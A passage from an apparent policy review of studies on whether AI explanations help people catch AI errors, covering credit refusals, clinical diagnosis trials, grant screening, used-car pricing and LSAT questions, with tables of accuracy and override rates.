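Lenders can use a language model either to put the scoring system's reasons into readable prose or to assess the application and then explain its own decision.

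The Dutch authority rejects the second kind of explanation. According to PPC Land, under the draft guidance a language model's explanation of its own answer is not valid under the GDPR, because the model can't evaluate its own parameters or training. A model asked for the square root of 9 may answer 3 and add that 3 times 3 is 9, which justifies the answer well but doesn't describe how the model arrived at it.

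A lender can still test whether the stated reasons fit the model's behaviour. It could take 200 old applications and change one fact at a time:

1. Change the fact given as the reason. If the model blamed income, raise the income to the level of approved applicants. If it still refuses and now blames credit history, income was at best part of the reason.
2. Change a fact that the model didn't mention, such as the postcode. If the refusal becomes an approval, the original explanation left out something that mattered.
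3. Run each version several times without any change. Language models can give different answers to the same question, and testers need to know how often that happens before they blame a changed fact.

Repeated failures would be good evidence that the stated reasons are unreliable. Passing is weaker evidence that they are reliable, because testers can try only the changes they think of. If a particular spelling of a surname makes the model more likely to refuse credit and nobody tests surnames, the explanation will still look faithful. American lenders must also give reasons that describe the factors actually considered, and a persuasive explanation doesn't establish what those were.

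Using the language model only to write the letter is much safer. The formula decides, ordinary software calculates how much each factor contributed, and the language model turns the results into prose. The lender can then check every letter automatically against the figures. If the shop assistant's letter misstated her income as €33,000, or added that she had recently changed jobs, which the formula doesn't consider, the software would hold it for an employee to correct.

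## Medical diagnosis: do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

If explanations help reviewers catch errors anywhere, they should do so in medicine. A doctor can compare an AI system's explanation with the scan, the patient's history and her own training, while a refused borrower can compare a lender's explanation only with what she knows about herself. The effect of explanations is also easier to test in diagnosis than in lending or child welfare. Researchers can take old cases with diagnoses confirmed by specialists, attach wrong advice to some and count how many doctors accept it, without risk to any patient.

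### Heat maps that exposed a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether explanations help clinicians catch AI errors. The researchers gave 457 American hospital clinicians nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians had to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

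Without AI help, the clinicians got about 73% of the diagnoses right. In other cases they also saw the output of an AI model, either a standard one or one the researchers had deliberately biased. One of the biased models diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, regardless of how their lungs looked.

The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an explanation with each output and the other 231 to see the output alone. The explanation was a heat map of the X-ray. When the model was biased, the map highlighted irrelevant features such as bones, which tend to be thinner in old people. A clinician who understood the map had good evidence that the model wasn't basing its output on the lungs.

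| What the clinicians saw | Change from the 73% baseline |
|---|---:|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

With the standard model, clinicians who saw heat maps gained 1.5 points more in accuracy than those who didn't, which could easily be chance. With the biased model, they lost about two points less. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about three points worse to seven points better, so the maps may have helped a little, done nothing or done slight harm. They probably didn't eliminate the loss, because even at the favourable end of the interval, clinicians with a heat map would have been about four points less accurate than clinicians with no AI.

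The result also doesn't show that every kind of explanation would fail. A clinician can see a coloured rib without realising what it implies about the model. A sentence such as "this model relies on signs of age" might have worked better, but someone would have had to discover the bias before writing it, and could then have fixed the model.

### Skin photos and the general public

More recent studies have compared heat maps with prose explanations. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments, one with laypeople and one with doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the work on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

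In the lay experiment, 623 people judged whether each of 12 skin photos showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and confidence level. Depending on their group, participants also saw a heat map, a set of similar images or a written rationale from a language model.

| Form of assistance | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
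|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Written rationale | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

Assistance raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8% across all groups and roughly halved the gap in accuracy between photos of light and dark skin. But the four forms of assistance rank in the same order in every column, so the forms that helped people more when the AI was right also hurt them more when it was wrong. This suggests that the explanations made people trust the AI more without helping them check it.

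Whether the written rationale helps on balance depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with the bare prediction, it raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects held, the rationale would be the better choice for any AI that was right more than about 58% of the time. A company that looked only at average accuracy would therefore choose the form that left its users worst at catching errors.

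An image classifier made the diagnoses, and GPT-4V, a general language model that can read images, wrote the rationales. In one case the classifier mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V justified the diagnosis by writing that one half of the mole didn't match the other. Such asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but this mole looked only a little uneven, and a layperson has no way of knowing how much unevenness is a concern.

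### Did the doctors resist wrong advice?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors had a much harder task. They saw a photo with no patient history and had to name the disease themselves. Their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI assistance raised this by 21.5 percentage points.

Doctors gained an average of 25.8 points with a prediction alone and 17.7 with a written rationale. In line with these averages, Zewe's MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best with a prediction and no explanation. But the difference isn't statistically significant, as DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) points out in its account of the published paper. The confidence interval in the preprint runs from about 21 points worse with the rationale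 to four points better. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that written rationales made doctors more accurate, and only weak evidence that they made them less accurate.

The rationales did clearly help doctors judge when they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 for doctors who received them, against 0.08 for doctors without AI. This could matter as much as a few points of accuracy, because a doctor who rightly doubts her diagnosis can order a test or ask a dermatologist.

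Xu and colleagues also found that wrong AI predictions hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, which they attribute to the doctors' expertise. This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the doctors had little accuracy to lose. Suppose a doctor, working alone, would correctly diagnose ten of 100 photos that the AI gets wrong. Even if he copied the AI every time, his accuracy on those photos would fall by only ten percentage points. On the other 90, replacing his own wrong answer with the AI's would not change his score.

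On the same task, 320 medical students deferred to the AI more often, which offers some support for the researchers' view. But the researchers count someone as deferential if all their correct answers came on photos that the AI also got right. A student who ignored the AI but knew little about skin disease would often fit that description too. The same problem affects the finding that the most deferential people had been the least accurate on their own.

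### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The most encouraging result for written explanations comes from a trial that Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues published in April 2026, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In the trial, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from text and scans. A control group worked without AI. The others got advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

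Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group, which had no AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who got only a diagnosis. Those who saw the list of five diagnoses were not statistically significantly more accurate than the control group.

The researchers conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors to identify and correct the model's errors. Their figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model suggest something different. (The ranges cover cases in which the explanation itself was correct or incorrect.)

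| Format | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists agreed when it was right | Radiologists agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first entry) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists accepted wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as without it, but they accepted correct advice more often with it. Fewer mistaken overrides are a worthwhile benefit, as the bank example showed, but a regulator who requires explanations to help catch errors wants reviewers to reject wrong advice more often.

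Part of the improvement came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The reasoning group still did better after a statistical adjustment for this. When the researchers kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the scores were 94.0% with reasoning and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

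The list's failure is surprising, because doctors learn to work through lists of possible diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so a radiologist stops searching for a sixth. If they are right, a hospital that adopted the list because it resembled good medical practice would have made its reviewers worse at catching errors.

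### Smaller gains among other specialists

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, an eye-tracking study of 76 dermatologists, also found that explanations helped. The dermatologists scored 79.9% with plain AI support and 82.7% with explanations. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but while 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

In another experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, and finally with heat maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the maps, but the further gain from the maps wasn't statistically significant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, the review that describes this experiment, rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

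Specialists therefore seem to gain a little from some explanations. A hospital shouldn't assume that its own system's explanations will help, because the formats that didn't help also looked reasonable beforehand.

### Medical students and misleading explanations

Medical students fared much worse in a randomised trial by Teng, Tan and colleagues, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (2026). The 111 students hadn't yet begun their main hospital training. They answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with no explanation, a correct AI explanation or a misleading one. The researchers wrote the misleading explanations to sound plausible, often by drawing a false conclusion from accurate premises.

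| Group | Accuracy | Mean confidence (scale of 1 to 3) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No explanation | 21% | 1.42 |
| Correct explanation | 23% | 1.90 |
| Misleading explanation | 9% | 1.92 |

Solan (2026), in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy*, reports that true and misleading explanations raised students' confidence by about the same amount. When students who saw a misleading explanation answered incorrectly, they chose the answer it promoted 70% of the time.

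The trial is good evidence that novices can't tell a sound medical argument from a skilful false one, but poor evidence about how much harm explanations do on balance. Students without help scored about as well as if they had guessed among five options, so the questions were probably far too hard for them. Oddly, a correct explanation raised the score by only two points. If a false argument can lead most students to a wrong answer, a true one should be able to lead many to the right answer, unless it pointed to its conclusion less directly. The explanations were also either entirely right or entirely wrong, which the researchers acknowledge may overstate the effect in real use.

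Hospitals should still take the result seriously, because junior doctors often make the initial assessment at night, when nobody more experienced is nearby.

### Writing down a diagnosis first

One popular remedy is to make doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Zewe reports that the dermatology team suggested this might work better than more detailed explanations. The Dutch data protection authority's "cognitive forcing" is based on the same idea. A doctor who has already recorded a diagnosis can compare it with the AI's, and has examined the scan without knowing what the AI found.

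Xu and colleagues directly tested the order of diagnosis and AI advice. Half of the participants diagnosed each photo before seeing the AI's advice. The others saw the advice first, then reconsidered the photo with the advice hidden. Among doctors given written rationales, the share classified as fully deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's advice came first. The researchers call their findings "clear evidence" for having the human diagnose first.

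That claim is too strong, because the order made no detectable difference to final accuracy in either experiment and the measure of deference has the weakness described above. Among laypeople, the rise in deference wasn't statistically significant. The result fits the theory that early advice anchors people, but it isn't yet enough reason to expect that doctors would make fewer mistakes if a hospital changed its procedure.

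In other studies, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, but there was no comparison group that saw the AI first. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, inexperienced doctors read children's X-rays on their own and then again with AI. Their initial diagnosis was right for 87.5% of patients. The AI led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and to abandon a right one in 1.5%. Missed fractures fell from 129 to 100.

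Committing first therefore doesn't stop people from giving up a correct answer. It may also leave them too sure of an answer they keep. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms alone and then saw an AI's output. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings but their confidence in 19.2%, and confidence rose far more often than it fell. The added confidence is useful if the AI confirms a correct reading, but if both are wrong, the resident is less likely to ask for help. The study had no group that read the mammograms twice without AI, so the AI may not have caused all of the increase.

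Some evidence also supports the opposite order. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic support in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. Early advice can bring to mind a rare disease the doctor would never have considered, while late advice has to change her mind. The two findings are compatible, because early advice probably makes people follow the AI more, which improves diagnoses when it is right and worsens them when it is wrong. The best order would then depend on how accurate the AI is and how harmful its mistakes are.

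Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer takes time. Suppose an emergency department takes 200 X-rays a day. If doctors already examine every image, typing "no fracture" first might take 20 seconds per image, or a little over an hour a day. But if the hospital bought the AI so that doctors could skim the images it considers normal, reading each one independently might take an extra two minutes. That adds six hours and 40 minutes a day, nearly a full shift, and may cancel the saving that justified the purchase.

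To reduce the work, a hospital could require an independent diagnosis only for a random tenth of images and for every image where a mistake would be especially dangerous. From the random tenth, the hospital could also estimate how often the AI's advice corrected a wrong diagnosis and how often it made a correct one wrong.

### When the AI is better than the reviewer

All of this assumes that the doctor has something to add. A study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026 makes that assumption harder to defend. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes the system, MAI-DxO, which imitates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, question one another and decide which test to order next. The company tested it on 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on more ordinary emergency cases. In these simulations, the AI and the doctors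 both started with little information and had to ask for more.

| | Difficult cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 80% |
| Generalist doctors with reference materials | 36% | 47% |

Without reference materials, the doctors got 22% of the difficult cases right, according to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. The report also notes TechCrunch's objection that generalists are a weak comparison because hospitals would normally give such cases to specialists or a team. That objection is fair for the difficult cases, but it matters less for the emergency cases, which are closer to a generalist's usual work and where the gap was still 33 points. Researchers at Harvard and a Boston hospital also found that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors on tasks that included actual emergency patients' records, according to Michigan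 Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026).

When an AI is much more accurate than the doctor, her overrides help only if she rarely rejects its correct diagnoses. Suppose the AI diagnoses 1,000 difficult cases and gets 830 right. A doctor who always used her own diagnosis instead would get 360 right. If she overrides more selectively and corrects 30% of the AI's 170 errors, she fixes 51. To do more good than harm, she must then reject fewer than 51 of the 830 correct diagnoses, or about 6%.

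Correcting a diagnosis is also harder than reversing a yes-or-no decision about a loan, because a doctor who correctly rejects one disease still has to pick the right one from hundreds. In the radiology trial, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning got 80 of every 100 diagnoses right. Radiologists rejected roughly five to seven of those and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. Yet Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists. The radiologists must therefore have corrected fewer diagnoses than they got wrong by overruling GPT-4, so at least half of the time when they rejected a wrong diagnosis, they replaced it with another wrong one.

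Hospitals should keep the override, because average accuracy describes a system that is working normally. If a nurse has attached another patient's scan to the file, an AI that is right 83% of the time will confidently base its diagnosis on the wrong scan, and a doctor who notices should overrule it at once. Jabbour's biased models are another example, since clinicians could not have learned of the fault from accuracy figures that predated it. The doctor may also know something that isn't in the file, such as that the patient has stopped taking his pills.

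A doctor needs a different reason to override an accurate AI than a less accurate one. When the AI is right far more often than she is, reaching a different diagnosis is a weak reason to override it, but noticing a specific error, such as an X-ray from the wrong patient, is a strong reason at any level of accuracy. Hospitals could train doctors in the difference and ask them to note what they saw, as long as the note takes seconds. Requiring a justification for every override can discourage overrides, as the Polish job centres showed.

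Sending disagreements to a third party works better in medicine than in most fields, because a blood test or biopsy can often show which diagnosis is right. Xu and colleagues suggest getting a second human opinion when the AI substantially changes a doctor's initial assessment. But hospitals couldn't do this for every disagreement, because if doctors diagnose about 47% of emergency cases correctly and the AI about 80%, they must disagree on at least about a third of cases.

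Another option is to divide the cases between doctors and AI. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared doctors with an AI model that looked for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition, on chest X-rays. The AI was often more accurate when the doctors were unsure, and the doctors were more accurate when the AI was unsure. The best strategy was to have the AI read every X-ray first and pass the ones it was unsure about to the doctors, which did better than either alone.

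This directs doctors' limited time to the cases where it helps most, but it depends on the AI assigning low confidence to diagnoses that might be wrong. A biased model can assign high confidence to all its diagnoses of patients over 80, including the wrong ones. A hospital that divides cases this way should therefore have doctors check a random sample of the high-confidence cases too. It would also have to decide whether this leaves enough human oversight to satisfy the law, since no doctor would read most of the X-rays before the diagnosis took effect.

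### What a written case leaves out

Almost all of this evidence comes from people diagnosing cases on a screen. Doctors in the dermatology study couldn't touch the skin or ask how long the rash had been there. With a real patient, they would have more information independent of the AI, the kind that helped Allegheny County's screeners make good decisions despite wrong scores. In this respect, the experiments probably make doctors look worse at catching errors than they are.

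Other features of the experiments make clinicians look better than they would in practice. Participants know they are being watched, and they can stay alert more easily because they see far more errors than a good working system would make. Half of the AI models in Jabbour's study were biased, and the AI in the dermatology and radiology studies was wrong about a fifth of the time or more. Most of the experiments were short, with nine to 25 cases per person, so they can't show what habits form after a year. Since the experimental conditions skew the results in both directions, a figure such as the radiologists' 30% can't be assumed to hold on a hospital ward.

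Accuracy scores also count all mistakes equally, even though missing a melanoma can kill a patient, while mistaking a harmless mole for one leads to an unnecessary biopsy. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assess the harm that wrong decisions could cause. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) similarly notes that Microsoft's simulation didn't establish what would happen to patients.

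Studies in working hospitals are rarer and often weak. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure*, which reviews research on the condition used in Jabbour's vignettes, found only six evaluations of AI tools in clinical settings. Half were randomised, most took place at a single centre, and they gave little guidance on handling user errors or malfunctions. 박 reports that Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

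Researchers can also test clinicians in a simulated ward, which is closer to real practice than a vignette. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, doctors examined mannequins representing patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while an experimenter played the nurse and asked for a prescription. Some of the AI's recommendations were unsafe. This kind of test costs more than an online survey, but it includes interruptions and a physical examination without putting anyone in danger.

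A hospital can also collect its own test cases before launch. It could run the AI for two months without showing doctors the output, then compare the AI's diagnoses with what later tests and treatment revealed. The AI's mistakes would serve as the planted errors. Doctors who hadn't treated those patients would review them, half with the AI's original explanations and half without. The hospital would then know before launch whether the explanations helped doctors reject the wrong diagnoses.

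## Screening proposals and checking facts: do written explanations expose wrong advice?

A radiologist who doubts an AI's advice can look at the scan again or order another test, but someone who screens grant applications has only the proposal, and may never learn whether a rejected project would have worked. Language models now advise on such decisions and can give a fluent rationale for every recommendation. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of these rationales through a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on 48 real proposals.

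### More rejections at the same rate of agreement

The proposals were entries in a 2024 global health equity competition run by MIT Solve, which supports projects with a social purpose. Evaluators decided which entries were good enough for the next round. According to *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier paper on the experiment by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 72 of the evaluators were experts with ties to MIT Solve and 156 were community screeners. The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of three conditions: no AI, a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject the proposal, or the same recommendation with a written rationale.

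Without AI, 54% of evaluators' decisions matched what GPT-4 would have recommended. With AI, about 75% did, and including a rationale made little difference to that overall rate. These figures come from a company blog post about a newer version of the paper, Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*. In the 2025 version, the increase is 19%, which probably means percentage points.

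The advice also made evaluators 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. The rationale mattered most when GPT-4 recommended rejection on a subjective criterion, such as a lack of originality. Evaluators followed its advice on subjective criteria 12 points more often with a rationale than without one, but the rationale had no significant effect on objective criteria. Experts were swayed as easily as non-experts.

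Some of those rejections were mistakes, at least when judged against the decisions of four experts. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that the rationales "substantially" increased the number of good proposals that evaluators wrongly rejected, and made correct overrides less common. Wright gives no figures for either effect, so it is hard to tell how many good proposals the competition would have lost. According to Okoone, the rationales also led evaluators to pass fewer weak proposals.

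Together, these effects can leave the total number of errors unchanged. Suppose that 40 of 100 proposals deserve to go through, and evaluators make these mistakes:

| | Advice alone | Advice with rationale |
|---|---:|---:|
| Good proposals rejected | 10 | 18 |
| Weak proposals passed | 20 | 12 |
| Total errors | 30 | 30 |

A bank's fraud team might welcome the second column. The organizers of a competition for unusual ideas probably wouldn't, because a later round can remove a weak proposal but can't bring back a rejected one. Lane and colleagues also saw signs that rationales led evaluators to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential, a change that neither total accuracy nor the override rate would reveal.

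### Did the rationales make decisions better?

In the 2025 paper, evaluators made better decisions with GPT-4's recommendations than alone, with or without written rationales, and the rationales added no further improvement. In the newer version that Wright quotes, only recommendations without rationales improved decisions. Both versions support giving evaluators the recommendations, but neither gives a reason to add rationales.

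Evaluators were more likely to follow GPT-4 when its rationales were persuasive and consistent across the criteria. Suppose its rationale for rejecting a proposal cites a weak team, an unoriginal design and a vague plan. An evaluator might treat these as three independent reasons to reject it, though a single misreading of the proposal could have produced all of them.

Mouse-tracking data were more encouraging, since evaluators who clicked more on GPT-4's objective reasons for rejection were more likely to override it, especially when it gave them a rationale. If GPT-4 claimed that a team had no prototype, for example, evaluators could look for one in the proposal. But the clicks may not have caused the overrides, because someone who already suspected a mistake would also click more.

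The benchmark is also limited, because a "wrong" rejection means only that the four experts would have passed the proposal, and a project they disliked might still have succeeded. GPT-4 is well behind current models, which would probably give better advice and write more persuasive rationales. The experiment doesn't show which change would matter more.

### Better decisions, no more errors caught

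An experiment with used cars separates accuracy from error detection more clearly. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. Participants saw photographs, technical details and a verdict from GPT-5.1, which was right for 75% of the cars. Three car experts had supplied the right answers. Half the participants also saw a written explanation.

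| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode the AI when it was wrong | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The explanations raised overall accuracy from roughly 62% to 65%, entirely because people followed correct advice more often. People overrode wrong advice slightly less often when they saw explanations, but that difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval for the override rate with explanations runs from about 32% to 44%, so the explanations may have made people a little more likely to override wrong advice or moderately less likely.

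The explanations mostly made participants more willing to agree with an AI that was usually right. A company that measured only accuracy would mistake the resulting gain in accuracy for better oversight. If GPT-5.1 had developed a fault and started to misprice every diesel car, the explanations would have given buyers little or no extra protection.

Participants would have done better still by never overriding the AI. Across all conditions, they rejected its verdict in 30.5% of decisions, and more than two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. They were about 1.4 times as likely to override a wrong verdict as a right one. Because the AI was wrong 25% of the time, that ratio had to exceed three for their overrides to do more good than harm. The participants weren't car dealers, and their fixed fee gave them no financial reason to take extra care. A buyer spending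 her own money might check more thoroughly.

Mishra and colleagues also tested a different kind of transparency by showing some participants separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, as well as the combined verdict. This reduced overrides of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. People trusted the AI more when the separate verdicts agreed, but didn't become more careful when they conflicted.

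The researchers deliberately chose cars for which the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. In many real systems, agreement would be a reasonable sign of accuracy, so the participants were less foolish than the result suggests. A provider should still check that agreement predicts accuracy in its own system before showing reviewers whether the verdicts agree.

Making written explanations more persuasive doesn't seem to help either. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared written rationales of varying persuasiveness with predictions alone. The rationales made people rely on the AI somewhat more, but had no substantial effect on accuracy at any level of persuasiveness. There was some early evidence that the most persuasive rationales made decisions worse.

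### When checking costs less than doing the task

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, who ran the maze experiments, offer the main account of when explanations help. People who receive advice can accept it, check the explanation or do the whole task themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort against what they stand to gain. An explanation can therefore reduce overreliance if checking it takes less effort than doing the task.

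Stanford HAI describes an earlier experiment that did not meet this condition. People worked with an AI on a reading comprehension task and could check its answer either by doing the task themselves or by examining its summary and explanation. Both took about the same effort, so it isn't surprising that many simply accepted the answer.

Suppose, for example, that a fact-checker knows her AI is wrong about one claim in ten, and that she spends 30 minutes on corrections and apologies for each mistake she publishes. If a check always reveals the mistake, it saves her an average of three minutes per claim, so it is worth doing only if it takes less time than that. She won't research a claim from scratch, which takes ten minutes. She will check an explanation if that takes two minutes, but not if it takes eight.

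If the AI improves until it is wrong only once in 50 claims, checking saves her an average of 36 seconds per claim, so even the two-minute explanation is no longer worth checking. As systems improve, either their explanations need to become quicker to check or employers need to insist on the check anyway.

Whether a check is worth making also depends on who is harmed by a mistake. A loan officer who wrongly confirms a refusal may lose nothing, while the applicant is denied a loan. Even a 30-second check can therefore seem like wasted effort to the officer.

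### A maze, a source and a law school test

The maze experiments fit the account well, because the coloured path made the error visible at a glance and the turn-by-turn directions didn't.

A cited source can work in a similar way. Someone who doubts a language model's claim about a vaccine can look for one number on the cited page instead of researching the whole subject. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it listed its sources. But participants opened a source only 22–28% of the time, so easier checking can't be the whole reason. Warren and colleagues suggest that people may have responded to the sources' credibility. The researchers who ran the experiment had vetted the sources, but a chatbot's users can't assume that anyone has.

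The best result for written explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants saw the AI's answer alone or with one of three kinds of support:

| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
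| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the language model's explanations helped people answer more accurately and detect more errors. Judging from the figures, the AI answered about 60% of the questions correctly. People who read its explanations therefore scored about 12 percentage points higher than the AI alone, while those who saw only its answers scored lower than it did.

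The task probably helped participants, because an LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it. A reader can compare each step of an explanation with the text. If a step changes "some lawyers" to "all lawyers", she can spot the mistake without knowing any law. Few loan files or grant proposals are so self-contained. Even on LSAT questions, participants failed to recover from more than half of the AI's errors.

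### True statements and wrong conclusions

The used-car result is harder to explain by the effort that checking takes. An explanation might point to a scratched door or high mileage, and a participant could confirm either in seconds, yet explanations didn't help people reject wrong verdicts.

A likely reason is that checking the statements in an explanation isn't the same as checking its conclusion. An explanation of a car's price can correctly mention a scratched door and high mileage but give them the wrong weight. In the maze, by contrast, the coloured path showed that the solution itself was impossible. The account based on the effort of checking therefore seems to need a stricter condition, that the explanation must make the error easy to see. A rationale for rejecting a grant proposal as unoriginal would fail this test if its facts were true, because a reader has nothing definite to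 compare the judgement with.

People may also skip the explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 online participants to predict whether university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds considering the advice. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the plainly wrong answer. Of the participants who saw that explanation, 87% didn't follow the instruction.

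That 87% overstates the problem. Spillner and colleagues admit that they hid the instruction too well, and they put it in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's correct first answer. A sensible person might also have read the instruction and ignored it. The more useful finding is that people spent about 46% less time on their final decision when the AI agreed with their first answer, as the cost-of-checking account would predict, since they had little to gain from reading further.

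That habit saves time, but it rarely catches mistakes that the reviewer and the AI share. If a caseworker and an AI both misread a payslip in the same way, the caseworker will see that they agree and move on without reading the explanation, even if it would have revealed the mistake. A planted-error test should therefore include errors that reviewers are likely to make themselves.

Spillner and colleagues also cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which procedures that made people think before accepting advice reduced overreliance more than explanations did. Participants liked those procedures less, which could matter to a company that chooses between designs using user satisfaction surveys.

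### Arguments for and against an answer

If a one-sided rationale mainly persuades people, the AI could also give reasons to doubt its answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on problems that participants would struggle to check. High school graduates each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, to difficult maths, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They could earn a bonus for judging correctly.

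| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, every kind of explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, as measured by how much more often they accepted the right ones. That gap was 6 points without an explanation, 16 points with the one-sided argument, and about 21 points with either the full reasoning text or arguments for and against. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell the difference.

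People accepted wrong answers least often with the two-sided format, and an override requirement depends most on people rejecting wrong answers. But each group had only 25 people, who together judged about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be chance. The reduction from 54.2% to 46.9% is about half that. The format deserves a larger trial before anyone builds it into a product.

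When participants found the full reasoning text unhelpful, which happened in 43.5% of cases, they judged the answer correctly 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.8% when they found it helpful. They apparently took confused reasoning as a warning that the answer might be wrong, and were often right. A company that made the text more readable could remove that warning without making the answers more accurate.

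Showing arguments for both sides could also do harm. If the model always writes an equally good case for each side, the reader learns nothing about which one to believe, and someone who already knows the right answer may change her mind. Among participants who said they knew the answer immediately, accuracy was 80.0% without an explanation and 61.5% with arguments for and against, though this subgroup was small.

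According to Okoone, Lane and colleagues have also suggested showing evaluators reasons both to accept and to reject a proposal. That might offset the tendency towards rejection in their experiment, but it would double the reading. An evaluator with 50 proposals might read only the reasons that support the recommendation.

### Putting the evidence next to the verdict

Another approach is to show people the material behind the AI's verdict. Warren and colleagues asked 208 online participants to judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims like those on fact-checking websites. Participants saw the verdict and the AI's level of certainty, and could open two evidence documents. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, for instance because the two documents contradicted each other.

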